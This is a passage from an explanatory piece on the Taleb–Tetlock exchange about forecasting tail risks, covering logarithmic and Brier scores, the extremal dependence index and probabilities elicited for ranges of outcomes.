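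Taleb and colleagues also ask what difference it would make to raise the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. It would probably make very little. Tetlock and colleagues had already given a better example, asking what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%. A change that large could justify buying masks and ventilators even if nobody knew how many people would die. Neither side offers evidence that any forecasters could have reliably detected such a change.

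The exchange gives little support to the idea that ordinary people judge tail risks well, and neither side suggests asking the public. Superforecasters may lack professional knowledge of a subject, but tournaments select them for unusual accuracy. Extreme value theory requires statistical training and good data.

Tetlock and colleagues accept that tail risks need different scores. One option is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose a disaster strikes after one person gave it a 1 in 100 chance and another gave it 1 in a million. On the simpler version of the Brier score, they get 0.98 and 1.00, almost the same penalty. On the logarithmic score, they get 4.6 and 13.8, which penalizes the second forecaster much more for nearly ruling the disaster out. If nothing happens, their scores differ by at most about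 0.01 under either method.

They also mention the extremal dependence index, which the statisticians Ferro and Stephenson proposed in 2011 to judge warnings of rare events:

EDI = (log F − log H) / (log F + log H)

Here H is the share of real events that the warnings caught, and F is the share of non-events that set off a false alarm. Warnings no better than chance score 0, and the score approaches 1 as H approaches 100%. Unlike many older measures, the score doesn't automatically shrink towards zero as events become rarer. But calculating it still requires some events to have happened, so it can be used for floods and storms but not for extinction.

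Their last suggestion, which comes closest to what Taleb wants, is for forecasters to give probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as the chances that a war between China and the United States would kill more than a thousand, a million or a hundred million people. The answers would show how each person thinks probability falls as outcomes get more extreme, which a single probability cannot show. Researchers could ask the public and experts the same questions, but they would have to try more than one response format before treating the answers as what people believe.
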